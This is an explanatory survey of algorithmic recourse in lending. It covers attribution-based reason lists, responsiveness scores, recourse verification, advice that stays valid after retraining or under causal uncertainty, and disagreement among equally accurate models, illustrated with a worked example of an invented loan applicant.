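According to Cheon and colleagues, American lenders typically run an attribution method on the refused application, take the factors with the highest scores, and automatically turn them into a list of standard phrases. One such method, SHAP, uses cooperative game theory to estimate how much each factor adds to the result. Another, LIME, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near the applicant and uses the simple model's weights as the scores.

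A high score means that a factor mattered, but the applicant may not be able to change it, and changing it may not be enough. Cheon and colleagues give the example of a model that uses only two facts, whether a person is 60 or over and whether they have at least $60,000 in savings. On their made-up data, the most accurate model approves younger people with savings and refuses everyone else. A 65-year-old whose notice lists "savings" might put money aside for years, but the model would refuse them however much they saved.

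An applicant may also be able to change a factor, but not by enough to reverse the decision on its own. Suppose the invented applicant could raise her income by at most $20,000. Income is her largest shortfall compared with the average applicant, but the raise would only take her score from 3 to 7.

Cheon and colleagues propose ranking factors by a *responsiveness score* instead:

responsiveness of a factor = changes to it that win approval ÷ all changes to it that the person could make

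The count includes automatic side effects, such as a person getting older while their account history gets longer. Suppose the invented applicant could remove one or both missed payments, or, in steps of $5,000, raise her income by up to $40,000 or add up to $20,000 to her savings. One of the two changes to missed payments works, so that factor scores 1/2. Only the two largest of the eight raises work, so income scores 1/4. No permitted increase in savings is enough, so savings score 0 and don't appear on the list.

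The ranking depends on which changes count as possible. If the raises went up to $100,000, 14 of 20 would work and income would rank first, though getting a raise would be no easier for her. Cheon and colleagues suggest a version that accounts for how hard each change is, but it needs the same uncertain estimates of effort as other recourse methods.

The researchers tested the usual lists on three public lending datasets, including the home-equity one, and with three kinds of model. They ruled out only changes that nobody could make, so the results overstate what real applicants could do. The table covers people whom the linear model refused. A "useful factor" is one that a person could change to win approval without deliberately changing anything else.

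| Dataset | Had a useful factor | Had to change several factors | Could not win approval | SHAP lists with no useful factor | Same, after removing unchangeable factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 77.3% | 70.3% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% | 100% | 65.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% | 46.8% | 33.1% |

In the German results, nearly three quarters of refused applicants had a useful factor, but none of their SHAP lists included it. Removing unchangeable factors before ranking the rest helped, though most lists still contained nothing useful. That filter checks whether people in general can change a factor, but not whether changing it would reverse this applicant's refusal.

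Lists based on responsiveness scores contained only useful factors because the method selects for them, but many people get no list. With the home-equity data and the linear model, 59% of refused applicants had no single useful factor to report. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people whom no change could help, and alerting the developers or regulators instead. For people who must change several things at once, they suggest a warning.

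Regulation B requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, even if the applicants can't act on them. This is sensible, because people may want to challenge a refusal even when nothing they could change would reverse it. Lenders could add advice based on responsiveness scores, but it could not replace the required reasons.

### Missing amounts and directions

Even a useful factor can mislead if the notice doesn't give an amount. In a second test, Cheon and colleagues used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, and examined the 23,459 people it refused in the Give Me Some Credit data. One person was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66% or at anything below about 50%, but not at 55%. If the notice listed only "credit utilisation", this person could cut theirs to 55% and be refused again.

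The direction of the change can be just as unclear. Income appeared in 48.1% of SHAP's lists but was useful in only 20.6% of those. For one applicant earning 4,100 a month, the only income change that would have won approval was a drop of at least 581. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would learn such a pattern, or be allowed to. Cheon and colleagues' model learned it from lending data, although no lender was using that model.

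Fewer than 7% of the lists contained even one factor that people could act on without further information, meaning that changing it helped, kept helping beyond a certain point, and required moving it in the direction most people would expect. No list consisted entirely of such factors. A linear model avoids both problems, but its notices would still need to give the amount of change required.

### Proving that nothing would work

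In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) call a decision *fixed* when no action open to the person would change it, and they call the search for such cases *recourse verification*. Integer programming can already prove that a linear model offers someone no recourse. Their method extends such proofs to any model whose features take a limited number of values. It lists every profile the person could reach (the *reachable set*) and runs the model on each one, and the refusal is fixed if the model refuses them all.

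In the earlier case, missed payments count for life and the applicant can add at most $10,000 to her income and $10,000 to her savings. If she can add each sum only in full, her reachable set has four profiles, with scores of 3, 5, 6 and 8, and the lender would refuse them all.

The number of profiles grows very quickly as features are added. Kothari and colleagues therefore split the features into groups that can change independently, list the possibilities for each group, and combine them. A lender can reuse these lists for every model it considers. If a list is incomplete, the method can still find a change that works, but it will not classify a refusal as impossible to change.

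A lender can sometimes tell that an applicant has recourse without running the model. Suppose the applicant could reach profiles that match those of 10% of the people in a dataset who repaid their loans. A model that wrongly refuses fewer than 10% of those who repaid must approve at least one of these profiles, so the applicant has recourse.

One of their examples shows how an accurate model can permanently deny people approval. The model uses two facts, whether a person has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both can change from no to yes, but not back. The most accurate model refuses everyone for whom both are true, so those people can never be approved. In the made-up dataset, this affects 42 people, 15 of whom would have repaid. A real lender might never discover the mistake, because it sees repayments only from people it approves.

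On the home-equity data, 22.3% of XGBoost's refusals were fixed, almost the same share as for the linear model. For a *random forest*, another method that combines decision trees, the figure was 31.3%. The two methods were about equally accurate, so a lender could leave fewer people without options by choosing XGBoost over the random forest. However, these rates can vary a lot. Cheon and colleagues trained their own XGBoost model on the same data and found that 53.1% of its refusals were fixed.

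Kothari and colleagues also tested whether existing recourse methods could detect fixed refusals. When Ustun and colleagues' method enforced only simple limits on each feature, it appeared to find a solution for about 99% of the people the linear model refused. The true figure was 77.8%. The method did not account for links between features, such as the one between account history and age.

DiCE, a method that offers several options, did worse on the XGBoost model. It proposed impossible changes to 42.1% of refused people and found no changes for another 42.7%, although about half of that second group did have an option. Only about 15% of refused people got advice they could follow even in principle. Kothari and colleagues consider the impossible advice more harmful than a failed search, which at least produces an error message.

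Their proofs cover only limits that apply to everyone, so a person who can't work more hours may have no recourse even if the audit finds some for them. They therefore recommend using such audits to identify models that leave people without recourse, not to certify that a model is safe.

### What a useful notice still assumes

Even if a lender named a change that would work, the advice would still depend on four assumptions that Barocas and colleagues identify. The first is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. "Earn $5,000 more" could mean finding a new job or waiting for a raise. If the lender also scores length of employment, taking a new job may not get the applicant approved, because it resets that length to zero. Waiting may work even with a smaller raise than the lender asked for, because length of employment keeps growing.

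Another assumption is that the lender can tell from its data which changes are equally large. Two lenders with different data could give the same person different advice, and neither would have measured how difficult the changes would be for her.

The advice also assumes that a credit decision is separate from the rest of a person's life. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance is unlikely to stay in their current one to improve their length of employment. They might not know that it counts, because a short notice leaves out most factors, including those that must not get worse. If the lender told the invented applicant only to avoid missed payments, she might use $4,000 of her savings to keep up with her bills. After a year without missed payments, her score would be 9.8, and the lender would refuse her again. The lender could prevent this by also telling her that her income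 and savings must be no lower than they are now.

Finally, the advice assumes that the model stays the same, that moving in the recommended direction always helps, and that the only outcomes are approval and refusal. But lenders also set interest rates, so a borrower might follow the advice and qualify for an expensive loan she doesn't want, without learning that a different change would have got her a cheaper one.

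Better advice requires knowing more about the applicant, such as her health, her family and her plans. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox, because a lender would have to intrude on her privacy to respect her choices. People tell their lawyers such things, but lawyers must act in their clients' interests, and lenders have no such duty. A lender could choose the advice that is most profitable for itself. An interactive tool like Beretta's would let applicants explore the options without revealing their circumstances, but if they could test enough changes, they would uncover the model, which most lenders want to keep secret.

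## Does recourse survive changes to the model?

Recourse often fails when the model changes. Lenders retrain their models as new data arrive. Advice that asks for the smallest change is the most likely to fail, because the search for it stops as soon as the applicant crosses the decision boundary. If the invented applicant adds $23,400 to her savings, her score rises to 10.02, just past the boundary. If retraining then lowered the weight on savings from 3 to 2.99, she would be refused again.

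*Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) identifies three problems with recourse: models are retrained, people rarely carry out advice exactly, and small differences in the starting data can lead to different advice. Causal methods may also assume the wrong causes. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, lists 35 methods for making advice more robust, 18 of which deal with model changes. The survey also covers disagreement among models trained on the same data, which is the subject of the next section.

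### How often retraining breaks advice

In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) trained a model and generated advice for everyone it refused. They then trained a second model with the same type and settings on different data, and counted how much of the advice no longer worked. They used bail decisions from 1978 and 1980, student records from Jordan and Kuwait, and German credit data before and after a correction.

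The table shows the share of advice that failed. In each cell, the left figure is for Ustun and colleagues' menu method and the right is for Wachter and colleagues' search. A dash means the method found no advice to test. Logistic regression and the support vector machine are both linear models.

| Model | Bail, 1978 to 1980 | Students, Jordan to Kuwait | German credit, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
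| Logistic regression | 97% / 98% | 77% / 66% | 8% / 4% |
| Support vector machine | 3% / 100% | 90% / 100% | 100% / 0% |
| Random forest | 0.05% / 0.7% | – / 76% | 35% / 37% |
| Small neural network | 19% / 91% | – / 50% | – / – |
| Larger neural network | 0% / 0.1% | – / 30% | 0% / 0% |

Poor model accuracy doesn't explain these failures, since the two logistic regression models for bail were 94% and 95% accurate, yet almost all the advice based on the first failed under the second. Causal advice was not reliably safer. On the German data, none of it failed with logistic regression, but 96% failed with a random forest. The student figures are the least informative for lending, because each dataset had fewer than 130 students and a lender would rarely replace a model with one from another country.

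Rawal and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that cheaper advice is more likely to fail. For a linear model whose boundary moves a distance δ (delta) away from the applicants, the share of advice that fails is

1 − e^(−ρδ)

Here ρ (rho) describes how soon the search stops after crossing the boundary, and the average overshoot is 1/ρ. If the boundary moves by the average overshoot, 63% of the advice fails. The formula assumes the search is equally likely to stop at every step, so it is only a rough guide to real methods.

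Retraining can also help applicants. In tests on artificial data, some shifts left all the advice valid and others invalidated all of it, but an applicant cannot know which kind of shift is coming.

### Preparing for the worst retraining

The first method designed for this problem was ROAR (Robust Algorithmic Recourse), which Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) introduced in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*. It looks for advice that would still work after the most damaging retraining within set limits:

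minimise over x″: [the maximum over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_(w+δ)(x″), 1)] + λ × c(x, x″)

- x is the applicant as she is now, and x″ is the profile she should aim for. The search considers only profiles she is allowed to aim for.
- w stands for the model's current weights and δ for a change to them, so f_(w+δ) is the model after retraining.
- Δ is the set of changes that the method guards against. It can limit how far each weight moves, or limit the overall size of the change.
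- ℓ is the loss, which measures how far the retrained model is from approving the profile. The 1 stands for approval.
- The maximum picks the retraining that would do this profile the most harm.
- c is the cost of getting from x to x″, and λ sets how much that cost matters. In Wachter and colleagues' formula λ multiplied the miss, but here it multiplies the cost, so raising it makes the advice cheaper and less safe.

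The computer finds the most damaging change to the weights for the current profile, then moves the profile slightly to reduce the total. It repeats these two steps until the total settles.

Suppose the invented applicant goes a year without missed payments, which raises her score to 11. During that year the lender retrains its model, lowering the weights on income and savings by 0.5 each. Her score is now 1.5 × 4 + 2.5 × 1 = 8.5, and the lender refuses her again. With $16,000 in savings she would have scored exactly 10 and been approved. If Δ lets each weight move by up to 0.5, the robust advice is a clean record plus another $6,000 in savings. But if the lender never retrains, she would have been approved without the extra savings.

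The savings she needs depend heavily on the choice of Δ. If the limit of 0.5 applies to the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares), the two weights can't both fall by the full 0.5, and savings of just over $13,700 are enough. But if each weight falls by 0.6, even $16,000 leaves her with a score of 9.44. The lender has to choose the limits, and its record of past retraining is the obvious guide.

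Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on three pairs of datasets. The table shows their results for logistic regression. "Cost" is the total change across all features, after scaling, and "still valid" is the share of advice that worked under the second model.

| Change in the data | Ustun: cost, still valid | Wachter: cost, still valid | ROAR: cost, still valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected German credit records | 0.85, 53% | 1.02, 54% | 3.13, 94% |
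| Small-business loans from different years | 1.50, 16% | 3.57, 31% | 3.14, 98% |
| Students at a different school | 5.29, 43% | 8.37, 29% | 10.88, 67% |

ROAR's advice was much more durable, but it required between two and nearly four times as much effort as Ustun and colleagues'. A third of it still failed for the students, perhaps because the two schools differed by more than the chosen limits allowed.

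ROAR is also not guaranteed to find the most damaging retraining. As *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) explains, the inner step moves towards a local maximum, so a worse retraining may exist. For neural networks, ROAR works on a linear approximation, which can be inaccurate even for the original model. On the German data, only 78% of its advice for a neural network worked before the model changed.

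Jiang and colleagues' survey covers 18 methods for handling model changes. Ten of them, including ROAR, offer no formal guarantee. Some of the others certify advice only if it works for every neural network whose weights lie within a set distance of the current ones, which takes much more computing. Aiming for a higher score is simpler, but it may not be enough for complex models, because a profile can score highly while very similar profiles score badly. Several methods therefore require the similar profiles to score well too.

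ROAR is still a standard comparison. *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (2025) keeps ROAR's formulation and develops new algorithms for solving it. In an independent test, Ahmed and colleagues generated advice for a neural network trained on the German data and tested it on another trained on the corrected data. ROAR's validity fell from 90% to 68%. LARR's stayed at 100%, although LARR had failed for everyone in their COMPAS tests with the neural network.

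### Preparing for likely retraining

Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Recourse Action*, object that ROAR may make people pay to guard against a retraining that would almost never happen. Their method, DiRRAc, treats the future weights as random and tries to make refusal unlikely:

minimise over x: the maximum over Q in B of Q(the model refuses x)

subject to: c(x, x₀) is within a set budget

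Here x₀ is the applicant's current profile and x is the profile she should aim for. Q is a probability distribution over the future weights, and Q(the model refuses x) is the chance of refusal under Q. The lender estimates the average and spread of the future weights, and B contains every distribution whose average and spread are close enough to those estimates. Because B includes distributions of every shape, the method doesn't assume that the weights follow a bell curve.

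Suppose the lender expects the weights on income and savings to stay the same on average, but to vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2 each. With a clean record, the applicant's score would average 11. If the weights followed a bell curve, her chance of refusal would be about 11%. If the lender knew only their averages and standard deviations, the chance could be as high as 40%. Raising her savings to $16,000 would lower that worst case to about 9%.

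For a linear model, DiRRAc guarantees that the chance of refusal is no higher than the calculated figure, provided that the true distribution is in B. A person can still be refused, and the guarantee doesn't cover retraining of a kind the lender didn't anticipate.

In Nguyen and colleagues' tests with linear models, DiRRAc's advice was about as durable as ROAR's and had a lower cost. On the German data, 99% of DiRRAc's advice worked under the later models at an average cost of 1.62, compared with 94% and 3.88 for ROAR. On the small-business loans, both methods' advice always worked, at a cost of 1.74 for DiRRAc and 3.10 for ROAR. The researchers estimated the spread of the weights by training 100 models on different random parts of the original data. A lender could do the same, but this shows only how much the model varies when the economy stays the same. With neural networks on the German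 data, only 75% of DiRRAc's advice still worked, compared with 69% of ROAR's.

A lender may also have some idea of what its next model will look like. *Learning-augmented* recourse uses such a forecast to make robust advice less demanding, while limiting the damage if the forecast is wrong. For example, the lender might expect only the weight on income to fall, from 2 to 1.75. With a clean record, the applicant would then score exactly 10 and could skip the extra $6,000 in savings. But if both weights fell by 0.5 instead, her score would be back at 8.5. Saving only part of the $6,000 would still protect her against some wrong forecasts.

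### Landing slightly off target

Advice can fail under an unchanged model if a person doesn't carry it out exactly. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, give the example of someone who needs a $500 raise and gets $499.95. They measure the chance that such errors lead to another refusal. For a linear model with errors that follow a bell curve, it is

chance of refusal = 1 − Φ(m / s)

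where m is how far the target score lies above the approval threshold, s is the standard deviation of the score that results from the errors, and Φ (phi) gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. At the boundary itself m is 0 and Φ(0) is one half, so advice that aims exactly at the boundary fails half the time.

Suppose the applicant tries to build up her savings, and people who try this typically miss their target by about $2,000 in either direction. If she aims for the approval boundary, she has a 50% chance of refusal. Aiming about $800 above the boundary reduces that chance to 35%, about $2,600 above reduces it to 10%, and about $4,700 above reduces it to 1%.

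Pawelczyk and colleagues' method, PROBE, lets each person choose the risk of refusal they will accept. It adds a penalty to the usual search whenever the risk exceeds that level. This is more respectful of applicants than a single safety margin for everyone, because someone who can easily reapply may prefer a target that takes less effort to reach.

The table shows their results on the Adult dataset, where the favourable outcome is a prediction that someone earns over $50,000 a year. They set PROBE's acceptable risk at 35%.

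| Method | Linear model: failure rate, cost | Neural network: failure rate, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 46%, 0.62 | 50%, 0.30 |
| PROBE | 34%, 1.56 | 35%, 1.43 |
| ROAR | 0%, 3.56 | 0%, 19.8 |

PROBE's advice required much smaller changes than ROAR's, largely because it allowed a higher risk of failure. Few people would be happy to save for years and still face a one-in-three chance of another refusal. But ROAR was less dependable on other data. With a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, it found working advice for only 6% of people, while PROBE found some for everyone.

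PROBE's formula is exact only for linear models and approximate for others. It also assumes that people overshoot as often as they fall short, which seems optimistic for savings targets. Pawelczyk and colleagues provide a version for other patterns of error. PROBE doesn't guard against retraining, and its validity fell from 60% to 34% in the German credit test by Ahmed and colleagues.

### Small differences at the start

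A lender computes advice from an applicant's file, which may be slightly wrong or out of date. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021) proved that when the advice requires only the smallest possible change, an arbitrarily small error in the file can make the advice fail. In their experiments, errors of between a hundredth and a millionth of a standard deviation were enough.

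The proof assumes that anyone who can make a change can also make a smaller one. This is true of savings but not of missed payments, which come in whole numbers. The invented applicant can't clear exactly 1.75 missed payments, so a clean record gives her a full point to spare.

For linear models, the remedy is simply to compute the advice with a higher threshold:

new threshold = old threshold + ε × (size of the weights)

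Here ε (epsilon) is the largest error to guard against. When the error is a straight-line distance, the size of the weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. For income and savings that is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. To guard against a combined error of $1,000, which is 0.1 in the scoring rule's units, the lender would aim for a score of 10.36. The savings advice would rise from $23,400 to about $24,600. Any existing recourse method can use the higher threshold. There is no such formula for neural networks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' search method for them worked well for small errors but sometimes failed for larger ones.

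In these cases the advice stays the same but fails for a near-identical person. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, studied a different problem, in which near-identical people get very different advice. One person might be told to save another $20,000, while someone with $10 more in the bank is told to save only $1,000 more.

A step-by-step search for recourse can stop at a local minimum, so two searches that start almost at the same point can end far apart. Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest lender could exploit this by training a model under which two groups appear to need equally large changes to get a loan. The lender then makes the same tiny adjustment to each record in the group it favours, and the search finds much smaller changes for that group. In tests on loan and crime data, the recommended changes became up to 20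 times smaller. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) describes the same attack and lists reductions by factors of 2.3, 2.6, 4.5 and 20.1.

An auditor who ran the search only on the original records would see nothing wrong. Repeating the search on slightly altered records could reveal the attack, but the auditor might have to try many alterations. The attack would not work on the invented lender's rule, because a linear model with a standard measure of cost has no misleading local minima.

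### When the causal graph is wrong

Causal methods rely on a graph showing which features affect which. Data alone often can't determine the direction of an effect. In the earlier example, a raise of $27,000 was enough because it also increased the applicant's savings. But the same data might fit a graph in which savings affect income, perhaps because people with a financial cushion can hold out for better jobs. The $27,000 raise would then add nothing to her savings, and she would score only 8.4. A raise of $35,000 works under both graphs, so she would need a raise $8,000 larger to guard against relying on the wrong one.

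*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) proposed two ways to find recourse when several causal graphs fit the data equally well. Both start from a list of those graphs and estimate the equations for each. The worst-case method looks for the action that takes the least effort and works under every graph. The graph-weighted method gives each graph a weight and accepts an action if the graphs it works under have a large enough share of the total weight, such as 80%.

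A mortgage applicant's case illustrates the worst-case method. The data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving, and the action that takes the least effort under each causal graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under both graphs.

Sometimes no action works under every graph. In a simulated loan problem with eight graphs, the worst-case method found advice for 922 of 1,000 people when they could change their savings directly, but for only 19 when they couldn't. Requiring success under half of the graphs raised that number from 19 to 202, and more people got advice that really worked.

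In another simulation, relaxing the requirement gave more people advice, but the advice worked for fewer of them. With 20 features and 20 possible graphs, the worst-case method gave advice to 341 of 1,000 people, and it worked for 251. The graph-weighted method, which could ignore four of the graphs, possibly including the true one, gave advice to 436 people, and it worked for 184. All 436 pieces of advice had passed the method's own final check, so the check did not reliably predict whether advice would work.

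Li and colleagues recommend telling people which graphs their advice would fail under. Few applicants could use that information, but a regulator might. The methods also assume that the true graph is on the list and that no hidden factor affects two features at once. Only simulations can show how often the advice works, because nobody knows the true graph for real applicants.

### Should the lender keep its promise instead?

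Robust advice puts the burden of guarding against risks on applicants, who mostly don't control those risks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest shifting part of that burden by training models to rely more on features people can change and to behave more predictably on inputs similar to each person's data. This made robust advice available to many more people. Accuracy fell by up to 3% on two of their five datasets and not at all on the other three.

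A lender could go further and promise to approve anyone who follows its advice by a certain date, as Wachter and colleagues and Venkatasubramanian and Alfano proposed. The invented applicant would then need only her clean record, without the extra $6,000 in savings. She would score 11 under the old rule, and the lender would have to approve her even if she scored 8.5 under the new one. Rawal and colleagues add that lenders have their own reason to keep such promises, since breaking them would damage their credibility.

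Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reply that honouring old advice can hurt both the lender and the borrower. In their example, a bank promises someone a loan if they save a certain amount. By the time they have saved it, their working hours have fallen and the model predicts that they will default. If the bank lends anyway, it may lose its money and the borrower may go bankrupt.

This is a good objection to a carelessly worded promise, but in their example the borrower's circumstances changed, and a promise could require that income not fall in the meantime. The objection is harder to answer when retraining shows that the old model was wrong about people like the applicant, because lending to her might then do her real harm. Still, a score of 8.5 means only that she is riskier than the lender would like, and a lender could limit its losses by capping the size of the loans it promises.

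A promise seems better than robust advice for dealing with retraining. The lender decides when to retrain and knows how many promises it has made, so it can plan for the cost, while the applicant can only guess. That cost also arises only if the model changes, whereas everyone who follows robust advice has to do more either way. A lender would still have to watch for shifts caused by recourse itself, since many people acting on the same advice could change how well the old rule predicts repayment.

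The wording of a promise determines how much it covers beyond retraining. "Have $33,400 in savings" avoids the dispute that "add $23,400 to your savings" could cause if the file had the wrong starting balance. A margin of a few hundred dollars would cover small errors in following the advice. If the lender promised to approve her once she earns $67,000, it would bear the risk that its causal graph is wrong, but she would bear that risk if the promise also required savings of $15,400.

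The length of the promise matters just as much. Her missed payments may take a year to drop off her record, so a six-month promise would expire too soon to help. Saving $23,400 could take her nearly four years, and few lenders would want to honor an old rule for that long, so she would still need advice with a safety margin for a plan like that.

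## What if equally accurate models give different advice?

Even if the data never change, advice can depend on which of several equally accurate models the lender happened to choose. Suppose the invented lender finds two rules that predict repayment equally well. It already uses the savings rule. The income rule puts more weight on income:

savings rule: score = 2 × income + 3 × savings − 4 × missed payments

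income rule: score = 3 × income + savings − 4 × missed payments

Both rules require a score of at least 10 for approval. The applicant scores 3 on the savings rule and 5 on the income rule, so she fails both. Raising her savings to $33,400 would give her 10.02 on the savings rule but only 7.3 on the income rule. A pay raise of about $16,700 would satisfy the income rule but bring her to only 6.3 on the savings rule. A year without missed payments would satisfy both, with scores of 11 and 13.

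Equally accurate models can give different decisions as well as different advice. Someone who earns $50,000, has no savings and missed one payment would score 11 on the income rule and 6 on the savings rule, so whether they get the loan depends on which rule the lender uses.

### How often do good models disagree?

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposes two measures of this disagreement. Both start from a baseline model, h₀, the one a lender would normally use. They also use the set S of all models of the same type whose error rate is at most ε higher than that of h₀.

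*Ambiguity* is the share of people who would get a different decision from at least one model in S:

ambiguity = (1/n) × the sum over people i of [the maximum over h in S of 1(h(x_i) ≠ h₀(x_i))]

*Discrepancy* is the largest share of decisions that could change if the lender switched to a single other model in S:

discrepancy = the maximum over h in S of [(1/n) × the sum over people i of 1(h(x_i) ≠ h₀(x_i))]

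Here n is the number of people, and 1(…) equals 1 when the two models disagree about person i and 0 when they agree. Ambiguity can use a different competing model for each person, while discrepancy must use the same one for everybody.

In one example, 100 people fall into four groups of 25. Four linear models each misjudge a different group, so all four are 75% accurate. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100%, because everyone's decision depends on which of the four models is used.

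To calculate ambiguity on real data, Marx and colleagues used integer programming to find, for each person, the most accurate linear model that would reverse the decision about them. The person counted as ambiguous if that model's error rate was within ε of the baseline's. On COMPAS data about rearrest, with ε set at one percentage point, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across eight datasets about reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. It could also differ greatly between groups, as in predictions of violent crime, where it was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

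The baseline models in these tests were wrong about a third of the time, so models with similar accuracy could disagree on many predictions. Marx and colleagues proved that discrepancy can't exceed twice the baseline's error rate, plus ε. For a credit model with a 5% error rate and an ε of one point, the limit would be 11%. Ambiguity has no such limit, as the example with four groups shows.

A casual check can miss most of the disagreement between equally accurate models. When the researchers trained 1,100 models on the rearrest data by varying ordinary training settings, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. So a lender that tries a few alternative models and sees little disagreement shouldn't conclude that equally accurate models rarely disagree.

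Both measures also leave out disagreement about advice. The invented applicant doesn't count as ambiguous because both rules refuse her, but the advice to save more works under only one of them.

### A different random seed

Equally accurate models can come from different samples of data, from design choices such as which features to include, or from chance. For example, a neural network starts training with random weights, which depend on a number called the *random seed*, so a different seed produces a slightly different network. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a mathematical argument that multiplicity is inevitable when data are finite, so better engineering can't remove the problem entirely.

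In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021), Black, Fredrikson and colleagues measured how much these accidents affect advice. They generated advice from one network, then tested it on 100 others that differed only in the random seed and on 100 that started from the same weights but were each trained with one example missing. The table shows the results on three credit datasets for a method that looks for the smallest change and for their own method, Stable Neighbor Search ("Stable").

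| Dataset | Failed, one example removed | Failed, new seed | Stable: failed, new seed | Average distance, ordinary and stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 41% | 56% | 7% | 1.33, 3.40 |
| Taiwanese credit | 30% | 78% | 4% | 1.56, 3.50 |
| Home-equity credit | 30% | 43% | 0% | 0.24, 1.71 |

Advice is hard to defend if it fails because one other person's record was missing from the training data. Asking people to make larger changes does not reliably solve this. Moving further past a linear model's boundary always makes approval safer, but a neural network's boundary can bend, so moving away from one part of it may bring a person closer to another. In these tests, the size of the change explained at most 17% of the variation in how often advice failed.

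Stable Neighbor Search starts from an ordinary counterfactual and searches nearby for a profile where the network's confidence is high and its output changes slowly. It maximises the network's average output along a straight line from an all-zero input to the proposed profile. The resulting advice was much more consistent, but it required changes two to seven times as large.

### What does it cost to satisfy several models?

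A lender could look for advice that works under all the models it might have chosen. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, derived an upper limit on how much applicants must change, on average, to satisfy two models at once. The limit rises with each model's errors among the people it refuses, and with the average gap between the two models' scores for people either model refuses. Two models can therefore have the same overall accuracy and still require large changes from applicants who need to satisfy both.

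In the loan example, suppose the applicant's missed payments can't change and a dollar of income takes as much effort as a dollar of savings. The smallest change that satisfies the savings rule is then $23,400, and the smallest that satisfies the income rule is $16,700. Satisfying both takes about $11,500 more income and $15,700 more savings, a total of $27,200.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared methods that look for the smallest change with one that keeps its advice close to the profiles of real people. On two credit datasets, the realistic advice carried over better to other models in nearly every comparison, but it required larger changes. They proved that, under ideal conditions, the change it requires is less than twice as large as the smallest possible change, though they expect the difference to be larger in practice.

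*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) treats the search as a game. One player proposes a change within a fixed limit on effort, and the other gives more weight to the models that reject it most strongly. They repeat this, usually for 200 rounds. If the first proposal for the invented applicant were more savings, the income rule would gain weight, and a later proposal would include a raise.

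Jabbari then measured how much harder it is to satisfy many models than one. The test used 24 linear models trained on German credit data and covered people whom at least half of the models refused. Each person's features could change by a distance of at most 2, with each feature measured in standard deviations.

- On average, a single model offered an affordable change to 92.5% of people.
- For 64.4%, every model offered one, though not necessarily the same one.
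- For 57.2%, a single affordable change satisfied all 24 models.

Most of the drop came from cases where at least one model was too hard to satisfy even on its own. Only about seven points came from models requiring incompatible changes. With a budget of 5, Jabbari's method found a common change for 99.7% of people.

Advice that works on every model in a list may still fail on similar models. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, Jabbari found advice for every person tested that worked on all 24 linear models. But when tested on 50 new models of similar accuracy, none of that advice worked on all 50. A method that looks for advice that works across a whole region of possible models, instead of a list, succeeded 99% of the time.

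### Letting the models argue

Instead of choosing one model, a lender could keep several and take a majority vote, but an applicant they reject may need to make different changes to be approved by each model. Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2023), in *Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling (Technical Report)*, tested this on three datasets, with between 10 and 30 neural networks at a time. Advice based on one model in the majority worked, on average, for only 53% to 76% of the models that agreed with it. When they kept only advice that worked for the whole majority, up to 70% of people got none.

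Their alternative, *argumentative ensembling*, chooses the decision and the advice together:

1. Each model makes a decision and produces a counterfactual that would reverse it.
2. The method records a conflict between any two models that decide differently. It also records a conflict between a model and another model's counterfactual if that counterfactual would not reverse the model's own decision.
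3. If the lender prefers some models, perhaps because they are more accurate, a less preferred model can't attack a more preferred one.
4. Each model stands or falls with its own counterfactual.
5. The method looks for groups with no internal conflicts that can answer every attack from outside. It picks the largest group and uses that group's decision and counterfactuals.

In the paper's example, three models refuse a person and two approve. The three that refuse disagree about what should change. The first and third models' counterfactuals fail on the second model, and the second's fail on the first. One of the approving models ties for most accurate, at 87%, which protects the approving pair from attack. That pair is the largest group that can defend itself, so the person is approved even though most of the models refuse.

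This has some appeal, since three models that refuse someone for different reasons make a weak case for refusal. But the result depends on accuracy differences of one or two percentage points. Without the accuracy ranking, the first and third models would tie with the approving pair, and the tie-break would follow the majority and refuse the person. The procedure also treats approvals and refusals alike, so it could refuse someone most models would approve.

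Such reversals were rare. With no ranking of models, the decisions matched the majority's for 94% to 99% of people, and accuracy was usually similar. The method always found advice that worked for the chosen group, but on average that group contained only 31% to 58% of the models. When a person follows the advice and reapplies, the procedure starts again and may choose a different group. The advice would be dependable only if the lender kept using the group it was based on.

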